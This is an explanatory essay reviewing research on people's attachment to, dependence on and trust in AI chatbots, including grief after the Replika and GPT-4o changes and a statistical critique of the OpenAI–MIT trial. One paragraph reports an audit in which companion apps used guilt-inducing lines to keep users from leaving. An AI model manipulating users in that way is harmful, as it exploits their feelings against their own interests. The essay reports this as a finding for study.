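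All 899 respondents, in three samples, came from a Chinese online survey platform. Only 341 had ever had a romantic relationship with an AI, and the other 62% imagined one. In the second sample, people without this experience scored higher on jealousy and on treating the relationship as a game. Li and colleagues suggest that having an AI lover goes with a more mature and committed style of love. It seems just as likely that people who have never had one are bad at guessing what it is like, in which case most of the answers behind the scale describe popular ideas about AI romance.

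A love scale also can't replace a dependence scale. In the third sample, emotional dependence on AI correlated at 0.53 with self-sacrifice, 0.41 with companionship and 0.34 with jealousy, but hardly at all with the importance of looks. Instrumental dependence, or needing the AI for tasks, had zero correlation with feelings of intimacy but correlated at 0.45 with emotional dependence, so a researcher who asked only whether people "depend on" AI would lump together two groups with quite different feelings.

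Both teams collected this evidence by questioning each participant once, and Chen and colleagues also used the Yang–Oshio scale only once. Participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial did complete the ADS-9 and the PCUS more than once over four weeks. But repeating a scale doesn't establish measurement invariance, meaning that the scale measures the same thing in the same way at each wave and in each group. A participant who rates a statement about missing the chatbot on the first day of a study is guessing about an unfamiliar product, while four weeks later she is answering from daily use. Her answer could rise because her need has grown, or because she now understands the question differently.

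### Replacing "partner" with "chatbot"

The quickest way to make a scale for chatbots is to change a word in one about people, but some of the resulting items make no sense. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies whose adapted scales included items about buying or receiving gifts and visiting each other's homes. Respondents can only skip such items or invent a meaning for them. Other researchers borrowed scales of "brand love", which avoid this problem but treat the AI as a product. According to Li and colleagues, these scales leave out commitment and mostly reflect how well people think the product works.

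Items that still make sense can be worse, because a change in their meaning is easy to miss. Attachment researchers would call a woman avoidant if she prefers to keep her husband at a distance. A student who prefers to keep ChatGPT at a distance would also score high on avoidance, even though she has no relationship to avoid and is using it as most people use software. Chen and colleagues found that people with higher avoidance had weaker bonds (a correlation of −0.38), which would happen if many of them had little interest in the AI as company.

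Fear of loss also has a different source in chatbot use. In a couple, as Chen and colleagues point out, the other person may withdraw or leave, whereas a chatbot user may lose months of shared history when a company releases an update. Fear of losing a chatbot may therefore reflect a recent company announcement rather than the anxious temperament that may underlie fear of losing a partner. In a study with several waves, every participant's separation anxiety could rise in the week of such news and fall afterwards, without any change in how much they needed the chatbot.

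Adapting a scale can narrow what it measures. The original love scale for couples counts trouble concentrating on anything else as a sign of obsessive love. In the LAS-AI, the only obsessive-love items that survived the factor analysis were about possessiveness, such as jealousy of the AI's other users. A person who thinks about her chatbot all day but doesn't care who else talks to it would therefore score low on obsessive love, although her preoccupation is closer to what worries researchers of problematic use. The team also rewrote the items on practical love to cover the AI's ability to help instead of the suitability of a partner's family background. Comparing someone's scores on the two versions therefore can't show whether she loves her chatbot more obsessively or less practically than her husband.

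The ADS-9 has the same problem in the trial, since it was designed to measure dependence on people. Even if every item still made sense, it would be unclear what a given score meant. Most people would think nothing of a man who needs to talk to his wife every day, but might worry about one who needs to talk to a chatbot every day. A threshold for unhealthy dependence in couples doesn't show whether the same score is unhealthy in a chatbot user.

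Researchers could check an adapted scale by asking people with both a partner and a chatbot to complete both versions, then testing whether the items correlate with one another in the same way in both. Interviewing respondents about how they understood each item would be cheaper. The other solution is to write new items for chatbots, as Chen and colleagues did. Andree Hartanto's group did the same with an AI Attachment Scale, which it tested in five studies with 1,259 people from Singapore and the United States, according to Singapore Management University's research magazine (Research@SMU, 2026). The group has a separate scale for dependency on generative AI. New items fit the subject better, but researchers who use them lose the comparison with decades of research on human relationships, which is the main reason to use the word attachment.

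### Whether these bonds are attachment

In a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan summarises, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examine 12 original studies of robots, scripted chatbots and newer conversational systems. They conclude that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies have not yet demonstrated true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

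Their standard for attachment comes from the classic theory, in which the bond serves four functions. A person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress (a safe haven), draws from it the confidence to explore the world (a secure base), and suffers when separated from it. Liking a chatbot, using it often or feeling supported by it does not by itself meet any of these conditions. One of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, found that 90% felt moderate to high social support from it, but this alone does not show attachment, since people can also feel supported by a crisis line without being attached to it.

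The review is not exhaustive. The records of the original literature search had been lost, so the team checked each source against published records, dropping two and adding one. The review covers work only up to 2025, and some of the best evidence for attachment appeared in a journal in 2026.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026), who led the loneliness experiments with the companion chatbot, argues that users of companion apps form attachments that serve all four functions used in the review. As evidence of closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who described daily conversations, some of whom kept the app open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships, so a tendency to rate software generously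 doesn't fully explain the Replika result.

As evidence for a safe haven, he cites the drop in loneliness after a chat. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people in those experiments felt less lonely after their first 15 minutes with an unfamiliar bot, which is hardly long enough to form an attachment. The result shows that a chatbot can comfort people, but an attachment figure must be someone a person seeks out in preference to others.

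De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative. In a six-week study, students with a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university than students without one. In a survey, 18% of American teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interactions. Both findings fit the idea that a chatbot gives people the confidence to go out and deal with others. But a tool can help people socialise without their being attached to it, and neither finding shows that the confidence came from a bond with the chatbot.

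The studies De Freitas cites found the four attachment functions in different groups of people: Replika users in interviews, online workers in experiments, and students with a wellness app. Read strictly, attachment theory requires the same person to direct all four at the same figure. None of these studies shows that, but a questionnaire could test for it. Hu and colleagues (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues describe, built a scale around these four functions.

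Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. De Freitas counts one-sided bonds with celebrities and bonds with objects as attachments, while the review treats one-sided bonds with media figures separately. If a fan's bond with a singer who has never heard of her is an attachment, then a user's bond with a chatbot that answers and remembers her easily qualifies too. For predicting how a user will behave, the word matters less than whether the widower would accept a replacement.

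The best reply to the review is a study of separation, in which De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a beloved pet. If this were ordinary consumer frustration, disappointment should have risen at least as much as mourning. However, these users were predicting their reactions to a loss they had not experienced, and people enjoying a relationship may overestimate how badly they would take its end.

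De Freitas also thinks attachment is only half of the bond. People have a separate motive to care for others who seem distressed, and companion apps can appeal to it. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who stays after reading this may feel guilty rather than needy. Five of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed described guilt or anger towards the AI, including guilt at having neglected it.

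Current scales make these motives hard to separate. The HAABI's emotional-investment subscale combines two items about calming or comforting an upset AI with three about confiding in it or sharing news. De Freitas recommends measuring the two separately. He expects that if people withdraw from human company because they are caring for a chatbot instead, guilt and felt responsibility should predict the withdrawal even among people who are equally attached. That result would justify the separate measures.

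### Whether heavy use is an addiction

In the debate over addiction, symptoms could also have more than one cause. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating conversational AI as a possible behavioural addiction. They cite emerging clinical observations that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people, reinforcing harmful beliefs and, in rare cases, contributing to psychotic symptoms. Their paper is a viewpoint proposing a framework, so it cannot establish how often this happens or whether heavy use was the cause.

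Distress at separation from a chatbot can't show whether a user is attached or addicted, because both attachment and addiction predict it. Replika users who lost a feature felt grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of the concept, compares this reaction to withdrawal, but notes that the pattern is not clinically diagnosable. A man whose wife has died also longs for her, sleeps badly and can't think about much else, and this isn't taken as a sign that he was addicted to her.

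Loss of control and harm are better evidence. Abbey, for example, is trying to cut down, which the nurse has no reason to do. The research that Neuroscience News describes matched users' accounts to the standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. Those accounts are serious and show what the problem looks like, but they come from people who already described their use as addictive, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among people who talk to a chatbot every day.

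Attachment and problematic use may go together. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. In another survey, of 404 people, problematic use statistically accounted for a link between longer chatbot sessions and loneliness. Participants in both surveys answered only once, so the results can't show which came first. A strong bond might lead to compulsive use, or people who can't stop using a chatbot might come to value it more to justify the hours.

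### When a companion changes or disappears

Questionnaires about separation from a chatbot mostly rely on people imagining it, but companies sometimes cause real separations by changing or withdrawing their products. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which many users found colder. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o that February.

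De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after the two updates. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Expressions of sadness and anger about loss also increased. Many users wrote as if someone had gone or become a different person. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

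These reactions are real behaviour, a clear advantage over imagined grief. But they don't show how many users were upset, because the analysis counts posts rather than people. Suppose a forum normally has 1,000 posts a month, of which 130 are negative. About 400 more negative posts would raise the share to 38%, and forty unhappy people could write them all by posting ten times each. De Freitas acknowledges that people on Reddit are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users, and that the classification picks up wording and can't diagnose anyone.

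The larger change on the Replika forum fits his view that a companion app produces stronger bonds than a general assistant, but the two events also differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's change was abrupt and removed a sexual function, which some users took as a romantic rejection. Suddenly losing something they valued could have made Replika users angrier even if their bonds were no stronger.

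Some complaints after the GPT-5 switch were unrelated to emotional attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes users who had lost a companion, but also one who found that the new version reasoned poorly and contradicted itself. De Freitas and colleagues address this by looking at what people thought they had lost. Signs of poor mental health and wanting the old version back were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure. Attachment theory predicts this, but both measures came from the same posts. People who express themselves dramatically may be more likely both to call a chatbot their partner and to say they can't cope without it.

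Some users in these accounts refused a substitute. *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that people often tied a named companion to one model. It quotes a user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The app was the same and the new model could answer to the same name, but this user didn't see it as the same companion. General reliance on chatbots can't explain this reaction, since another chatbot was available immediately. Attachment to a particular companion explains it much better.

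The campaign also gave people a reason to describe their loss in the strongest terms. OpenAI had already reversed its decision once, so users could hope that a moving post would help reverse it again. Whether they believed the loss was final may also have affected their feelings. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online companion communities in *"Death" of a Chatbot* and found that people's understanding of such an ending depended on how final it seemed, whom they held responsible and how human they considered the companion. Two users with equally strong bonds could therefore react differently to the same update.

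Not everyone who grieves a companion tries to get it back. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study that interviewed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust and altered the companion's identity, and people gave up the relationship because of the grief this caused. A measure that counted only continued use would classify them as not dependent, even though they left because the bond mattered to them.

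Smaller separations happen often and without announcement. Of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed, 33 described distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory, and 25 described losing their shared history as something like grief. One participant logged in on a new phone and found that the AI had lost its memory of them.

None of this evidence includes a score from before the loss. When a company announces that it will withdraw a model, researchers could give users the HAABI's separation items a week in advance, then ask about their mood every day afterwards to see whether the people who expected to be heartbroken actually were. In the week-long loneliness experiment, people who only imagined the chats predicted a smaller benefit than actual users reported, so we can't assume that people predict the effects of a loss accurately either. Offering a replacement chatbot would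 help distinguish the cases. The nurse would probably feel fine as soon as it asked about her shift, but the widower probably wouldn't. The student might finally meet a deadline, unless the new chatbot distracted her too.

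## Trust in the chatbot

People can need a chatbot every evening without believing much of what it tells them. Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something when doing so could turn out badly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, similarly defines it as the willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.

Cognitive trust is a person's judgement that the other party is competent and reliable, and affective trust is the feeling that the other party cares about them. Suppose Nora's chatbot once told her that a pharmacy was open when it had already closed. Since then she has looked up every fact it gives her, but she still tells it about quarrels with her sister that she has mentioned to nobody else. She has little cognitive trust in the chatbot but plenty of affective trust.

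The two kinds of trust carry different risks. A wrong fact could send Nora to the pharmacy for nothing, whereas if she confides in the chatbot, it could reply coldly or a company employee could read what she wrote. How caring the chatbot seems doesn't affect whether an employee reads her messages, so Nora could trust the chatbot with her secrets and still distrust the company that stores them.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, found that between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information and advice on health, legal matters, elections, public services and climate change. Only 38% did so for personal relationships. But the question was about advice, and someone who would never take a chatbot's advice on her marriage may still like confiding in it.

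### Scales for two kinds of trust

The trust questions in the OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial come from research on financial advice. In *Cognitive and Affective Trust in Service Relationships*, Johnson and Grayson (2005) surveyed 349 customers of a British financial advisory firm. The researchers could distinguish cognitive from affective trust in the customers' answers, and found that some influences affected both while others affected only one. The influences they examined included the adviser's expertise, product performance, and how similar the customer felt to the adviser.

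Fang and colleagues cite this work for ten items in the March 2025 version of the trial paper, five for each kind of trust, which participants rated from 1 to 7. Investors risk their savings and can track their returns for years. Participants in the trial often discussed set topics, such as a dinner recipe or what they were grateful for, and most had little to lose if ChatGPT was wrong. Their ratings may therefore reflect a good opinion of the chatbot more than a willingness to depend on it. The results also have only one row for trust. If that row averages all ten items, Nora, with 2 for cognitive trust and 6 for affective trust, would get the same 4 as someone who rated every item 4.

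In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues examine research on trust at work. They conclude that the division into cognitive and affective trust is well established, but that researchers have rarely tested its validity.

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a scale made for AI. They wrote eight statements, tried them on respondents simulated by GPT-4, and then surveyed 1,000 Americans, 521 of whom had used a language model. They kept six statements in two groups named closeness (affective) and reliance (cognitive), with alphas of 0.89 and 0.78. The last column shows how Nora might answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

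| Group | Statement in paraphrase | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | I would be dismayed if my conversations with it suddenly stopped | 4 |
| Closeness | It responds caringly when I share worries about my wellbeing | 5 |
| Closeness | I put a lot of time into improving my prompts | 1 |
| Reliance | Its carelessness won't make my job harder | 2 |
| Reliance | I trust its results overall, but I have the last word | 5 |
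| Reliance | I tend to trust it more than other people | 1 |

Nora scores 3.33 for closeness and 2.67 for reliance. These scores make her look much less divided than she is, mainly because of the statement about having the last word. Someone who checks everything would strongly agree with it, but the scale counts agreement as trust. De Duro and colleagues noticed that people answered this statement oddly and suggest that many reacted only to its opening words. If agreement counted against trust instead, Nora's 5 would become a 1 and her reliance score would halve to 1.33. The researchers also dropped a statement about hallucinations, the false claims that language models sometimes produce, because it correlated with both groups of items, so no remaining statement is directly about whether the model gets its facts right.

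The two groups correlated at 0.94 after adjustment for measurement error. Very few people may be like Nora, or these statements may be too imprecise to identify them. The statistics did not clearly favour two groups over one, and De Duro and colleagues chose between these options partly on theoretical grounds.

Dismay at losing the chatbot is also part of emotional dependence, so the closeness score would correlate with a dependence scale even if trust and dependence were unrelated. The same statement makes it hard to track new users. People who had never used a language model averaged 7.42 on the 6-to-30 total, compared with 14.55 among users. Some of that gap must come from non-users having no conversations to miss and no prompts to improve, and beginners' scores could rise once they have conversations and prompts of their own.

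*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a scale on which people rate an AI between pairs of opposite adjectives. Ratings for "empathetic" and "caring" rose and fell together (affective trust), as did ratings for "knowledgeable" and "dependable" (cognitive trust). Each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.80 points more general trust, while affective trust had no significant association with general trust (0.30, with a standard error of 0.24).

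In the experimental part of that study, versions of the AI designed to inspire only affective trust raised general trust by 1.7 points over a version designed to inspire neither kind. Versions designed to inspire cognitive trust raised it by 2.7 points, and adding the affective design made no further difference. General trust therefore seems to depend mainly on competence, so a question about it could miss emotional reliance. Nora, for example, might well say that she doesn't trust her chatbot but still confide in it about her sister.

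### What people report and what they do

Researchers can also watch what people do. According to *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as daily assistants, work on human–AI collaboration typically treats trust as an attitude that people report, and reliance as behaviour such as adopting the AI's advice or changing its output. Someone can rely heavily on a chatbot in this sense without ever turning to it for comfort.

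People's reported trust in a chatbot often matches how they act on its advice. In an experiment with a language-model assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose reported trust was below 5 had a 65.1% rate of under-reliance (rejecting good advice), and people whose trust was above 8 had a 56.4% rate of over-reliance (accepting bad advice). When the assistant gave distrustful users arguments for its answer and trusting users arguments against it, under-reliance fell to 44.4% and over-reliance to 42.4%. Trust scores can therefore help predict and change behaviour.

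But people can also follow a chatbot's advice while rating it as unreliable. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback that exposed an unhelpful assistant's errors. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Some of this could be coincidence, since participants who would have chosen the same answer unaided also count as following the advice. Others may have had no better idea of their own.

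Without feedback, how often people followed the advice didn't depend on its quality. In one experiment, they correctly judged that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the others, but they didn't act on that judgment. Ratings mostly tracked behaviour across the experiments, so this result isn't a reason to give up on questionnaires, but a low trust score can't show that Nora is safe from bad advice.

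Checking a chatbot's answers is another behavioural measure, but people describe their own checking poorly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they verified a model's output completely but had accepted its summaries uncritically. Conversation logs only partly solve this problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, notes that logs record what people write next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. If Nora looked up the pharmacy's opening hours in another window, the chatbot's log would be the same as if she had believed its answer.

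Disclosing secrets comes closest to affective trust. For the March 2025 version of the trial paper, a language model scored messages from 1 to 3 for how much personal information, thought and feeling they contained. Mentioning one's job scores 2 for information, and describing years of insomnia scores 3. Participants who typed disclosed more than those who spoke. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places. If so, the score depends partly on who else is nearby. The trial also assigned some participants personal topics, so their disclosures were partly a response to instructions.

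Behaviour, such as how much a person confides in a chatbot, is not a purer measure of trust than a questionnaire. People might confide in a chatbot they hardly trust because they have nobody else to talk to, or trust it completely but have nothing to confide.

### After errors and with familiarity

Few studies seem to ask the same people about their trust in a language model over several days or weeks. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* calls for such research because its own data come from a single point in time. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct their own mistakes, each participant used the chatbot only once. The researchers plan to follow users over time, and they do not know whether self-correction still helps after repeated errors.

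*Generative Confidants* (2026) covers a longer period with users much like Nora. Participants kept a two-week diary of conversations in which they sought emotional support from generative AI, and the researchers interviewed 24 people. The diary form included questions about trust, and participants had to complete it at least three times. They filled it in after a conversation, so the diary would miss evenings when someone decided not to confide in the chatbot, which may be when trust was lowest.

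*Authorship Drift* (2026) reports changes in trust over a much shorter period than weeks. Its 302 participants wrote with the help of a language model, and their trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a 7-point scale. At that rate, someone who started at 4 would reach the top of the scale after about 27 turns, so the rise has to slow down and can't be projected over weeks of use. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In the same study, participants' confidence in their own ability fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn, although the researchers classified 57% of them as stable on this measure.

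In the British survey, regular users also trusted language models more in every area, though they may use them regularly because they trust them.

The clearest repeated measurements of how errors affect trust come from robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), two groups of 19 people rated their trust at nine points in one experiment. Trust was fairly steady over the first four ratings, then dropped after the robot broke their trust. By the last rating, the group that had received an explanation was nearly back to its earlier level, at 7.89, while the other group had reached only 6.21. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain with so few people.

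Trust regained after an apology may not last. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports trust ratings after a robot's success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short period of reflection. Participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust that the apology had restored, whereas those aged 25 to 30 kept it. Failures in giving information also reduced trust more than failures in delivering things, which is a bad sign for chatbots because they mostly provide information.

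An error need not affect both kinds of trust. De Duro and colleagues cite an experiment with social robots in which the robot's mistakes influenced cognitive trust and the topic of conversation influenced affective trust. If the same holds for chatbots, it could explain Nora's behaviour after the pharmacy error. It would also mean that a study with a single trust score might find only a small drop when one kind of trust had fallen sharply and the other had not changed.

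Over months, people can also stop using a product and so lose the chance to regain trust in it. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (2026), a review of research with older adults, describes a man with cognitive impairment whose GPS phone failed during a walk. He stopped using mobile phones for a while and began to trust one again only after his partner introduced a new phone that proved reliable.

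In a study with several waves, users who trust the chatbot less might drop out. Suppose five users rate their trust at 6, 6, 5, 5 and 3, an average of 5. If the user who answered 3 quits, the average of the other four is 5.5. Trust then appears to have grown with familiarity, although no one's trust has changed.

### Which came first, trust or dependence

In the March 2025 version of the trial paper, participants with more trust in the chatbot also ended the study more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured dependence every week from the first week of use, but they asked about trust only in the final survey. The two invented participants below show what a single measurement of trust misses.

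| | Trust, week 1 (not asked) | Dependence, week 1 | Trust, week 4 | Dependence, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Tom | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

In this example, Nora trusted the chatbot from the start and later came to need it. Tom came to need it during a bad month, then persuaded himself that it deserved his trust, because it is uncomfortable to rely on something one considers unreliable. Their records differ only in the first column. The trial's analysis controlled for early dependence, but this can't separate Nora from Tom because they started with the same dependence. Enjoyable chats in the last week could also have raised both scores.

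The analysis also controlled for other opinions from that survey, including whether participants saw the chatbot as a friend and how empathetic they found it. Both are close to affective trust, so the reported association reflects the part of trust that remains after adjusting for them, which may be mostly cognitive.

Asking the trust questions every week would have distinguished Nora from Tom. If people with high trust one week tended to become more dependent the next, it would be more plausible that trust leads to dependence, though loneliness could still have raised first trust and then dependence. To test whether trust is a cause, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that make more or fewer factual errors. But if errors affect only cognitive trust, researchers would learn little about people like Nora, who kept coming back for reasons other than the chatbot's accuracy.

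## The OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI jointly ran a four-week experiment that ended with the survey in which participants rated their trust. Fang and colleagues studied whether a chatbot's form and the subject of the conversation affect people's loneliness, contact with others, and dependence on the chatbot. Participants had to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The 981 people who finished produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

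### Nine groups and four outcomes

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode and a type of conversation. Participants either typed, spoke with a chatbot that had a neutral voice, or spoke with one whose voice was set up to be more emotionally engaging. Some could talk about whatever they liked, while others were given personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, or non-personal ones. These combinations make nine groups of about 109 people each, if the groups are equal in size. Because each mode has roughly the same mix of conversation types, a comparison of modes can include everyone, with about 327 people per mode.

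The researchers measured loneliness with the ULS-8, socialization with the Lubben scale, emotional dependence with the ADS-9 and problematic use with the PCUS. All figures in the table come from the March 2025 version. The last column shows how much higher or lower people scored if they used the chatbot one standard deviation more per day.

| Outcome | First score taken | Average first score | Difference with more use |
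|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Before the first chat | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialization | Before the first chat | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | After a week of use | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | After a week of use | 1.20 | +0.04 |

Waiting a week to first measure dependence makes sense when people have never used the chatbot, but it can hide changes during that week. Suppose the engaging voice raises dependence from 1.2 to 1.6 within days and then has no further effect, while people who type stay at 1.2. Researchers who measured change from the first score would find none in either group and conclude that the voice has no effect. They can avoid this problem by comparing first-week scores across modes directly, because random assignment made the groups alike on average at the start.

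Most participants used the chatbot very little. In the March version, they averaged 5.32 minutes a day, against a required minimum of five, and individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes, those with the neutral voice 5.56, and those with the engaging voice 6.16. The text group therefore fell short of the minimum on average, by the researchers' measure of time. Over 28 days, the overall average comes to about two and a half hours. The heaviest user spent about 13 hours in total. Abbey, the woman who considers herself married to her chatbot, used to spend more than that in a single day.

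According to the March version, 2,539 people enrolled, so only 39% finished. Only people who left after learning their group could have biased the comparison between groups. Suppose text and voice each start with 100 people, half of whom would end with a dependence score of 1.2 and half with 1.8. If people who don't need company find typing boring, and 40 of the low scorers quit the text group, the remaining 60 average 1.7. The voice group loses nobody and averages 1.5. Voice would then seem to reduce dependence even though it had no effect on anyone's score.

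### How the main finding changed

In the March version, Fang and colleagues reported that voice at first seemed better than text. With time spent held equal, people in the voice groups had better outcomes, including less loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation, and non-personal topics were associated with more dependence among heavy users.

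OpenAI's summary of the trial follows the March analysis. The company associated voice with better well-being when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes when they used it at length every day. It also reported that the engaging voice did not lead to more negative outcomes than the neutral voice or text. That result was reassuring for OpenAI, which sells an expressive voice feature, and nothing in the later revision contradicts it.

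The revision drops the claim that voice was better. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any assigned condition, although the conversations differed between conditions. The main result is now that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The subtitle has changed from "A Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Study" to "A Longitudinal Controlled Study". The trial did randomly assign people to conditions, as the revised abstract still states, but it did not randomize how long they talked.

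Both versions report on 981 participants and the same conditions, so a different analysis probably explains the change. The March version already contained one result that agrees with the later version. It came from a mixed model, a regression that accounts for repeated scores from the same person by giving each participant their own baseline, and it showed no significant effect of mode. A separate regression in the March version did show differences between the modes.

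The separate regression may have overstated how certain those differences were. It lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, a number that normally equals the rows of data minus the coefficients estimated. With one row per person, it couldn't be higher than 981. Five rows per person would make 4,905 rows, and subtracting nine coefficients leaves 4,896. This suggests, but does not prove, that the software treated each participant's five rows as if they came from five different people.

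A researcher learns much less about voice from five of Nora's answers than from one answer each from five people. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.8, treating them as independent makes the standard error of the difference between voice and text too small by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 2. A difference that appeared to be three standard errors from zero would be about one and a half away, short of the usual threshold of roughly two. The estimated difference would stay the same, but it could easily be due to chance.

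### Why adjusting for minutes can favour voice

Even with correct standard errors, a regression that controls for time spent can find a difference that voice did not cause. The mode affected how long people talked, and so did characteristics they already had, such as how much they wanted company. In the invented example below, each mode has equal numbers of two kinds of people. Voice makes everybody talk two minutes longer and has no effect on dependence.

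| | Minutes a day, text | Minutes a day, voice | Dependence, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants little company | 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Wants a lot of company | 6 | 8 | 1.8 |

Both modes average 1.5, so a direct comparison of the randomized groups correctly shows no effect. Adjusting for time means comparing people who talk for equally long. Among those who talk for six minutes, text users want a lot of company and score 1.8, while voice users want little and score 1.2. Voice then seems to lower dependence by 0.6 points, but the difference comes from how much company these users want.

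A regression does the same with a formula:

adjusted difference = difference in dependence − (slope × difference in minutes)

The slope is the difference in dependence per extra minute among people in the same mode. In the example, it is (1.8 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.3 points per minute. Voice users talk two minutes longer, so the adjusted difference is 0 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.6 points.

The same table fits a different explanation. Perhaps each minute of use adds 0.3 points of dependence, while speaking instead of typing subtracts 0.6. A voice user who talks for six minutes would then score 1.2, and one who talks for eight would score 1.8, as before. To prefer this explanation, a researcher has to assume that nothing else makes people both talk longer and depend on the chatbot more. The random assignment of modes doesn't support that assumption, because the trial didn't randomly assign how long people talked.

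Adjusting for a score from before the study would be harmless, since the mode can't have affected it. Adjusting for minutes also changes the practical question. A company deciding whether to offer voice needs to know what happens to people who get it, including any harm from the extra time they spend, and the unadjusted comparison measures this. Adjusting for minutes is an attempt to compare a minute of speaking with a minute of typing, which might interest a designer but would require a trial that controls how long people use the chatbot.

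The amount of bias in the real trial depends on the standard deviation of daily use. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot 1.81 minutes a day more than people who typed. If the standard deviation was three minutes, a value chosen for illustration, that difference is 0.6 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the March coefficient for dependence, 0.10, gives 0.06 points. A regression could therefore show the engaging voice lowering dependence by about 0.06 points even if both groups ended with the same average dependence.

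The claim that voice is good in small amounts and bad in large ones has the same weakness, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used voice. In the invented example, no text user chats for eight minutes, so comparing the groups at that level would mean extending the text group's line beyond its data. The real trial probably had some text users at that level, but people who typed for three minutes a day more than the minimum may have been unusual in ways that also affected their scores.

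### What the association with heavy use can show

The revised abstract focuses mainly on the association with voluntary use but gives no coefficients. The March version reports coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialization, 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. Fang and colleagues standardized daily duration, so each coefficient is the difference in questionnaire points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in daily use.

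These differences are small. The ADS-9 has nine items, so a difference of 0.10 points in their average is 0.9 points in their sum, or slightly less than one step on one question. The loneliness difference of 0.03 points is about a quarter of a step on one of eight questions, or 4% of a standard deviation. If the socialization score averages all six Lubben items, the difference in contact is 0.3 points on the 30-point total.

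Scaling the coefficients up to somebody who uses a chatbot for hours would be wrong, because nobody in the trial averaged even half an hour a day. With a standard deviation of three minutes, an hour a day would be about 18 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by 0.10 would predict 1.8 more points of dependence, but that assumes the relationship stays linear far beyond the data.

The coefficients also don't show that extra use caused any harm. Dependence almost has to lead to more use, because people who feel distressed without a chatbot will open it more often. This could be why dependence has the largest coefficient of the four. Suppose Nora gets on badly with a new manager in the second week, starts to rely on the chatbot in the evenings, and talks to it for ten minutes instead of five. Her dependence rose before her use did, but her record would look the same if the extra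 use had made her dependent.

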